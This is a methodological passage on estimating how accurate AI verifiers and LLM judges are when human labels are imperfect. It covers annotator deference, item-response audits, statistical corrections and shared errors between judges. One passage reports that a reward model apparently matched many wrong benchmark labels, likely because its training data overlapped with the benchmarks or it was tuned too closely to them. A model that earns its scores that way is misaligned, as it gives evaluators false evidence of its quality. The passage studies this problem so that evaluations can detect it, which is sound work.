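The annotators changed 34 (16.6%) of their individual judgements. Of these, 31 went from success to failure after the verifier had reported a failure. Two more moved towards success after the verifier had reported a success, and only one moved away from the verifier's verdict.

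Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so an annotator trusted its choice, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the filtered results. In another task, the agent listed services offered at UPS pickup points, and the same annotator accepted them because they sounded normal. The annotator later rechecked the screenshots and found none of the services there. In both cases, the verifier's objection was based on evidence the annotator could inspect.

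After the annotators saw the verifier's verdicts, their combined judgement still differed from the verifier's on about 9% of the records, down from 21%. But these totals would look the same if the annotators had accepted false objections as readily as true ones. The contractors who read CriticGPT's complaints about "flawless" answers could likewise have accepted false complaints.

The missing control is to show annotators deliberately wrong verdicts with equally fluent reasons. If annotators changed 15% of their judgements after real verdicts and 1% after deliberately wrong ones, most of the changes would probably be corrections. If they changed 12% after the wrong ones, persuasion would explain much of the effect. In a second useful control, some annotators would review their judgements without seeing any verdict, because people catch some of their own mistakes on a second reading.

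This uncertainty affects the verifier's published scores. Rosset and colleagues compare the Universal Verifier with two older verifiers on the same 106 records, using the labels that annotators chose after seeing the Universal Verifier's output. Its average kappa is 0.58, against 0.26 and 0.13 for the other two. The comparison has incorporation bias, because the Universal Verifier's output helped determine the labels used to score it. The Universal Verifier also scored highest on 140 records labelled by in-house experts, with a kappa of 0.64 against 0.44 and 0.31, but its designer had used those records to develop it.

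Rosset and colleagues also conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That holds for the informed labels, which annotators chose after seeing the verifier's verdict. For the labels they chose before seeing it, the verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. If the informed labels are more accurate, 0.39 understates how good the verifier is. We can't tell from the study how much of the difference between the two sets of labels comes from better judgment and how much from deference to the verifier.

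### Letting models choose what experts review

Disagreement with a single verifier is only one way to choose items for review. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to find suspicious labels among 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It describes how the chance of a correct answer to a question changes with the ability of the person taking the test. Here the "test-takers" are models, and a "correct" answer is one that matches the benchmark's label:

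chance of matching the label = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, and a sets how steeply it rises. The chance of matching the label is c for a very weak model and d for an extremely strong one.

On a well-labelled item, stronger models match the label more often and d is close to 1. If the label is wrong, stronger models choose a different answer more often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and ranked the items by how much better the curve with d = 0 fitted. That curve fitted better for 874 items.

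Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had wrong labels. But the labels used to check these items came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models. Strong models therefore both flagged the items and checked them, so the 95% may partly measure how consistently such models agree. A simpler ranking, based on how many of the ten strongest models rejected the label, reached 91.5%.

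Land and Bikel also assumed that every label in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, was correct. This assumption can only lower the measured precision, because any GPQA item that the method flags counts as a mistake. But it means they didn't test the audit on expert questions, where human and model judgements are hardest to check.

The audit is still a good way to decide what experts should read first, and it revealed what may be a real counterpart of verifier B. One reward model, a program that scores the quality of responses, agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit had identified as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. Scoring against the original labels would give the model credit for all of those agreements. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers had tuned it too closely to them.

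Photographs allow a stronger check, because people have relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The November 2026 study *Hard or Mislabeled?* ran 66 image classifiers on them and used one of the relabellings as the truth. Of the images where every classifier disagreed with the original label, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all images. The share was 69% by a second relabelling. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, so they aren't a perfect standard either.

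According to the first relabelling, 39% of the labels that all 66 classifiers rejected were correct. Automatically replacing labels whenever the models all reject them would therefore introduce many new mistakes. These images also have only about a fifth of all the wrong labels, so reviewing them alone would leave most mistakes in place. Unanimous rejection is a reason to have an expert check a label, but it can't replace the expert, and its absence doesn't show that a label is right.

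### Designing a fairer review

Developers should freeze the verifier and record its verdicts before the review starts. Otherwise they can adjust it to the experts' rulings and then score it on the same items. *AutoVerifier* (2026) inspected 80 cases where its verifier disagreed with the benchmark, but did not use the findings to change the verifier and continued to report scores on the original labels.

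The grading rules should also be fixed early. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators labelled 120 records of AI agents at work and found it hard to agree on whether an agent had followed company policy. They met once and decided to count an agent as compliant if its final result complied, even if the agent had corrected missteps on the way. Each then judged that question again, separately and only once. Without a rule like this, an expert might settle each dispute by whichever convention favours the more persuasive side.

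Experts should not know whether an objection came from a person or a model, since some may trust a famous model too much and others may resist it. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), physicists proposed labels for errors in physics reasoning, and so did two language models in a debate. The lead author settled the differences without seeing which source had proposed each label. The study did not score either of those models as a verifier, so no verifier had helped write the labels it was scored against.

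If graders supply only step numbers while the verifier writes paragraphs, the expert will know which objections are whose, even with the names removed. Putting every objection into the same short format helps, as does asking the expert for a verdict before showing any objection. The adjudicators in *Beyond Majority Vote* worked in a similar order, reviewing each passage of medical text for errors before reading the comments of the annotators and the model.

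The review should include items on which the verifier and graders agree, because these are needed to estimate the errors that both share. Mixing them in at random also keeps experts from assuming that every item contains a likely mistake. An expectation like this changed one clinician's judgements in *FindTheFlaws*.

Researchers should include some deliberately false objections to measure how often experts accept a bad argument. Suppose experts accept 90% of objections known to be true and 20% of those known to be false. If they accept 62 of a verifier's 100 flags, about 60 of the flags are probably real, since experts would accept 54 of the 60 real flags and 8 of the 40 false ones. The false objections must be as detailed and confidently worded as the verifier's own, because experts would reject clumsy ones too easily. They should also concern steps whose correctness is well established,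 for instance because Lean has accepted a faithful formal version.

Finally, experts should write down a specific reason for each ruling, such as the false equation, a counterexample or the passage that answers the objection. Others can then check the ruling, and an expert who can't give such a reason may notice that the argument was merely persuasive. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* required a written justification for every adjudicated label and kept the original labels, so readers can see what the adjudication changed.

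Written reasons also help separate real errors from differences in convention. *AutoVerifier* sorted disagreements into verifier errors, unclear reference answers, questions with several valid answers, and probable mistakes in the label. Experts should be free to leave a case undecided. If they confirm 70 of a verifier's 100 flags, reject 20 and can't settle 10, its precision is between 70% and 80%, and reporting that range is better than forcing a ruling on the last 10.

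## Can statistics recover a verifier's true accuracy from imperfect labels?

Expert review is slow, and even experts overlook some of the errors that a verifier and its graders both missed. Statistical methods are designed to estimate a verifier's true score from existing labels. They can work well, but without the true labels, each one depends on an assumption about how the verifier's mistakes relate to the graders'. The assumption holds for verifier A, which is perfect, but fails for verifier B, which copies its graders' mistakes.

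### Correcting for known grader error rates

If we know the graders' recall h and false-alarm rate f, and the verifier's mistakes are independent of the graders', we can calculate the verifier's true scores from simple counts.

1. The graders flag F of the N steps. They flag a share h of the E real errors and a share f of the sound steps, so F = hE + f(N − E). Solving for E gives E = (F − fN)/(h − f), a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.
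2. The verifier flags V steps, and the graders flagged J of the same ones. If x of the verifier's flags are real errors, independence means that J = hx + f(V − x), so x = (J − fV)/(h − f).
3. The verifier's recall is x/E, and its false-alarm rate is (V − x)/(N − E).

In the running example, the graders flag 200 of 1,000 steps, with h at 80% and f at 5%. That gives E = (200 − 50)/0.75 = 200 real errors, which is correct.

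| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps flagged (V) | 200 | 180 |
| Of these, also flagged by the graders (J) | 160 | 180 |
| Estimated real errors among its flags (x) | (160 − 10)/0.75 = 200 | (180 − 9)/0.75 = 228 |
| Recall: corrected / true | 100% / 100% | 114% / 72% |
| False-alarm rate: corrected / true | 0% / 0% | −6% / 4.5% |

The correction recovers A's true accuracy exactly. For B, it gives 228 real errors among 180 flags, which is impossible. Since the grader error rates are correct in this example, the impossible values come from mistakes that B shares with the graders.

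But plausible values don't rule out shared mistakes. Suppose verifier C catches 140 of the 160 errors that the graders caught and none of the 40 they missed. It also flags 60 sound steps, 5 of which the graders flagged too. C therefore has 200 flags, 145 of which it shares with the graders, and the correction gives it a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The true figures are 70% and 7.5%, so C's uncorrected scores of 72.5% and 6.9% were much closer.

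Impossible values are also harder to interpret when nobody is sure of the error rates. Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026) got such values in *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, which tested software that looks for strokes on CT scans. The software flagged 121 of 1,419 scans for a stroke caused by a blocked artery, and the reference diagnosis agreed on 119. They tried the correction with nine combinations of error rates for the reference, and six gave negative counts. They then drew 50,000 pairs of rates at random from a range they considered realistic, and only 15 pairs gave possible counts.

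They concluded that the reference diagnosis must have a recall above about 98.3% (119/121). That follows if the software and the reference make independent mistakes, because the reference then can't be expected to confirm a larger share of the software's flags than its own recall. But the same counts could arise if both missed the same strokes. Radiologists read the same scans as the software, and up to a third of these strokes don't show clearly in the first hours. Follow-up scans and later symptoms will have revealed some of them, but not every patient had a follow-up scan.

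### Where do the graders' error rates come from?

Someone has to measure the graders' error rates against a more accurate source. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to language-model judges and estimates the judges' error rates from human labels, which it treats as true. That is reasonable when people are much more accurate than the judge. But when a verifier may be better than its graders, treating their labels as true rules out that possibility in advance.

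Planted errors can be used to estimate the graders' recall, but graders may find planted errors more or less often than natural ones. If they found 90% of the planted errors and 80% of the natural ones, the correction would give A a false-alarm rate of 2.9% instead of 0%. If they found 70% of the planted errors, it would give A an impossible rate of −4%, even though A shares none of the graders' mistakes.

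Error rates measured on one kind of material may not hold on another, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines in language-model judges. The correction formula divides by recall minus the false-alarm rate, so a mismatch in rates taken from other material has a larger effect when that gap is small. A gap of 75 points multiplies the mismatch by 1.3, and a gap of 20 points multiplies it by 5. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one judge had a gap of 38 points on answers by Qwen 2.5 and 9 points on answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison of the two models, a correction that used the same rates for both ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence.

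Measuring the rates also takes human labels. Choi and colleagues calculated how many labels it would take to calibrate a judge to estimate another model's accuracy. For only 6 of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, calibration needed fewer labels than checking a random sample of the answers directly.

Latent class models try to avoid this step by estimating everyone's error rates from the pattern of verdicts. Yes-or-no verdicts from one verifier and one set of graders give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the share of real errors, two recalls and two false-alarm rates. Adding a third source of verdicts gives seven proportions and seven unknowns, which is enough if all three sources make independent mistakes. Allowing for shared mistakes adds more unknowns. A good fit doesn't show which assumption about shared mistakes is right, because models with different assumptions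 can all fit the data well and still give different recalls and false-alarm rates (Umemneku Chikere et al., 2019).

### What agreement rates can prove

Xu and colleagues use agreement rates instead of error rates to calculate an upper limit on the average grader's accuracy and a lower limit on the verifier's. If the verifier's lower limit is above the graders' upper limit, the verifier is more accurate than the average grader.

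The upper limit takes four steps.

1. Two graders who are both right give the same label, so they agree at least as often as they are both right.
2. Assume that one grader being right never makes another less likely to be right. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies.
3. Each pair's agreement rate is therefore at least the product of their accuracies. This also holds if a grader is paired with themselves, since that agreement is 100%.
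4. Over all pairs, including these self-pairs, the average product equals the square of the average accuracy. The average accuracy is therefore at most the square root of the mean agreement.

Suppose three graders agree with one another 80% of the time. Of their nine ordered pairs, six have an agreement of 0.8, and the three that pair a grader with itself have an agreement of 1. The mean is 0.867, and its square root is 0.931, so the average grader is right at most 93.1% of the time.

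Xu and colleagues also use an approximate form that leaves out the self-pairs, which here gives √0.8, or 0.894. This limit is tighter, but it can be wrong if graders differ in ability. For example, if one grader is always right and another is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of yes-or-no items. The approximate limit is then 77.5%, which is below their average accuracy of 80%.

The verifier's lower limit compares its verdicts with an aggregated label, such as the graders' majority vote.

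1. Where the aggregated label is right, the verifier agrees with it exactly when the verifier is right.
2. Where the label is wrong, the verifier agrees with it only by giving the same wrong answer.
3. Assume that on those items the verifier gives the right answer more often than that wrong one.
4. The verifier is then right at least as often as it agrees with the label, so its accuracy is at least its agreement rate.

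If both assumptions hold, a verifier that matches the majority vote of the three graders above on more than 93.1% of items is more accurate than the average grader.

### How the limits did in tests

Xu and colleagues first checked the two limits on tasks with known answers. They generated images containing 20 to 40 objects and asked ten online annotators to name the most common colour in each of 100 images and the most common shape in each of another 100. The average annotator was right about 84% of the time on colour and 54% on shape. Both assumptions held, and both limits fell on the correct side of the true accuracies.

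On the shape images with wrong human labels, the weaker of two image models was right 57.9% of the time, which matches 11 out of 19 images. That is only slightly more than half, which would be a thin margin if there were two possible answers. With five possible shapes, the margin is comfortable because the wrong answers are spread over four of them.

The researchers then applied the method to published results on language tasks. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The exact upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy was 90.4%, and a model called SemBERT matched the aggregated labels on 91.9% of 10,000 items. The paper reports more than 99.9% confidence that SemBERT was better than the average annotator, but that figure uses the approximate limit of 87.9%. With the exact limit, the same formulas give about 70% confidence.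 Nobody knows the true labels for these items, so the method's assumptions remain untested there.

### Where the verifier's limit fails

A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so the lower limit assumes that the verifier is right on more than half of the items the graders got wrong. A meets this assumption because it is right on all 80 of those steps. B is right on only 4 of them, so its lower limit of 98% is higher than its true accuracy of 90.8%.

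This can lead to a false certificate. Suppose the labels in the running example are majority votes by three graders, who were unanimous on 900 steps and split on 100. Of the 80 wrong labels, 30 came from unanimous votes and 50 from split votes. The average grader is right 92% of the time, and the exact upper limit is 97.8%.

| | Agreement with the labels | Above the 97.8% limit? | True accuracy |
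|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 92% | No | 100% |
| Verifier B | 98% | Yes | 90.8% |

Even without sampling error, the method certifies B as better than the average grader, although B is worse. It can't certify A, because a perfect verifier agrees with the labels only as often as the labels are right. The same problem affects any verifier that improves on the labels by often disagreeing with them.

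The method is most useful when many graders make different mistakes, so that their combined label is much more accurate than any one of them. A verifier can then beat the individual graders while staying close to the combined label. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of reliable labels to check the assumptions. But the assumption about the verifier concerns only items the graders got wrong, and a small random set may contain few of those.

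### Counting errors that nobody found

Capture–recapture, the relative of error seeding, estimates how many errors exist from how far two searches overlap. Suppose graders find 160 real errors, a verifier finds 180, and 144 are common to both. The graders found 144 of the verifier's 180, or 80%. If the searches are independent, the graders also found about 80% of all the errors, so the total is 160/0.8 = 200. The usual formula gives the same result:

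total errors = 160 × 180 / 144 = 200

Nobody needs to know either side's recall in advance, but someone must first remove the false alarms, because a false alarm from one side would otherwise count as an error that the other side missed.

B finds 144 real errors, and the graders found all of them too. The estimate is 160 × 144 / 144 = 160, which leaves out the 40 errors that both missed. B's recall appears to be 90% and the graders' 100%.

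The estimate can also be too low when neither side copies the other. In the earlier example with 120 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones, the graders and the verifier each find 160 errors, 140 of them in common. The estimate is 183 instead of 200 because both sides are more likely to find the obvious errors than the subtle ones.

If two searches focus on different kinds of problem, the estimate will be too high. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers mostly flagged different paragraphs. This small overlap could mean that many problems remain undetected, or that people and models were looking for different kinds of problem.

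Small counts make the estimate unstable. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a person found four errors in how cancer papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of those four and three others, which gives an estimate of 4 × 4 / 1 = 16 errors. If GPT-5 had found one more of the person's four errors, the estimate would have dropped to 10.

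More searches can help, but they may all miss the same items. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine attempts by people and models to pick out relevant studies for a literature review. Of the 316 studies confirmed as relevant, 84 were kept by all nine attempts and 7 by only one. The researchers had confirmed relevance only for studies that at least one of their original workflows put forward, so the 316 could not include a study that all of those workflows missed.

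### Do verifiers make independent mistakes?

Measurements of shared mistakes mostly compare models with one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the paper's measure, the three votes carried about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Using models from different companies did not help much. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

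Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on a task like SNLI, treating the majority vote of 100 people as the truth. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Across three datasets, the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes, while ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. A standard latent class method that assumes independent mistakes was right 70.7% of the time on the main dataset, slightly less often than a simple majority vote of the models (72.0%).

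These correlations have the same weakness as a verifier's score, because they count every disagreement with the reference label as an error. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge makes independent mistakes on 4% of items. Each judge appears to be about 92% accurate. But they usually reject the same wrong labels, so their apparent errors have a correlation of about 0.46, even though their real errors are independent.

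Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels could distort their estimate. Reversing up to 10% of labels at random raised the correlation among ten weaker judges only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels made little difference. For a judge that appears to be 92% accurate, bad labels could account for much of its apparent 8% error rate.

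Other results have the same ambiguity. Four models disagreed with the Lean labels of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues on 26 proofs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated a decision model's errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected, but human raters were unanimous on only 5 of the 72 items that several of them had rated.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that two verifiers accepted 112 and 251 invalid proofs. Nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that both models missed had reasoning or structural errors, such as circular arguments and incomplete proofs. The paper suggests that verifiers struggle with flaws that require looking at the whole argument to find. Human graders may well struggle with them too, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

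There is less evidence about mistakes that models share with people. In the review of cancer papers, the limitations that models listed overlapped more with one another than with those the experts listed, and the experts tended to list different limitations from each other. In the literature screening, whenever only one attempt kept a study, that attempt was a human's. These results suggest that people and models notice different things, so human labels may be more independent of a verifier than another model's labels would be. But neither study tested a verifier trained on labels from the people who grade it, which is when it is most likely to copy their mistakes.

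### Auditing the items that nobody disputed

Auditing a random sample of the items on which the verifier and graders agree is a direct way to find mistakes they share. If 1% of those agreed labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Finding none therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the error rate among agreed items. For other sample sizes with no errors found, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items audited.

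Such an audit could reveal more about A's accuracy than the agreement limits can. Suppose experts side with A on all 80 disputed steps, and an audit of 300 of the 920 agreed steps finds no errors. At most about 9 of the agreed steps are wrong, so A's accuracy is at least 99.1%. Its recall is at least about 96%, even if all 9 are missed errors.

The same limit constrains recall much less when errors are rare. If A found 20 errors in the 1,000 steps and may have missed up to 9 more, its recall could be anywhere between about 69% and 100%. Auditors who care most about recall should therefore concentrate on steps that both the verifier and the graders passed.

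The calculation also assumes that errors on the audited items are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found that a rule-based verifier's errors on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. Some of that correlation may come from the difficulty of the problem, which the study did not separate out. If errors in an audit were clustered as strongly, 300 items drawn eight to a problem would provide about as much information as 64 independent ones, and the upper limit would be nearly 5%. It is better to audit one item from each of many problems.

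Grouping items by a model's stated confidence can make an audit sample more informative, even if that confidence is unreliable. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers with 200 human labels. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they took the same number from every group.

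All these limits depend on which mistakes the auditor can recognize. B and the graders agree on 980 steps and are both wrong on 76 of them, so a random sample of 300 of the agreed steps would contain about 23 shared mistakes. A flawless auditor would find them all, but one who misses the same mistakes as the graders could find none and report that fewer than 1% of the agreed steps are wrong.

If the auditor notices half of all errors, an audit of 300 items that finds none supports an upper limit of 2% on the error rate, not 1%. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* had a recall of 44%, which would raise the limit to 2.3%. Both limits assume that the auditor is equally likely to notice every error. A larger sample won't reveal a type of error that the auditor never recognises. To find it, the auditor needs something the original graders lacked, such as a formal proof, a new test or specialist knowledge.
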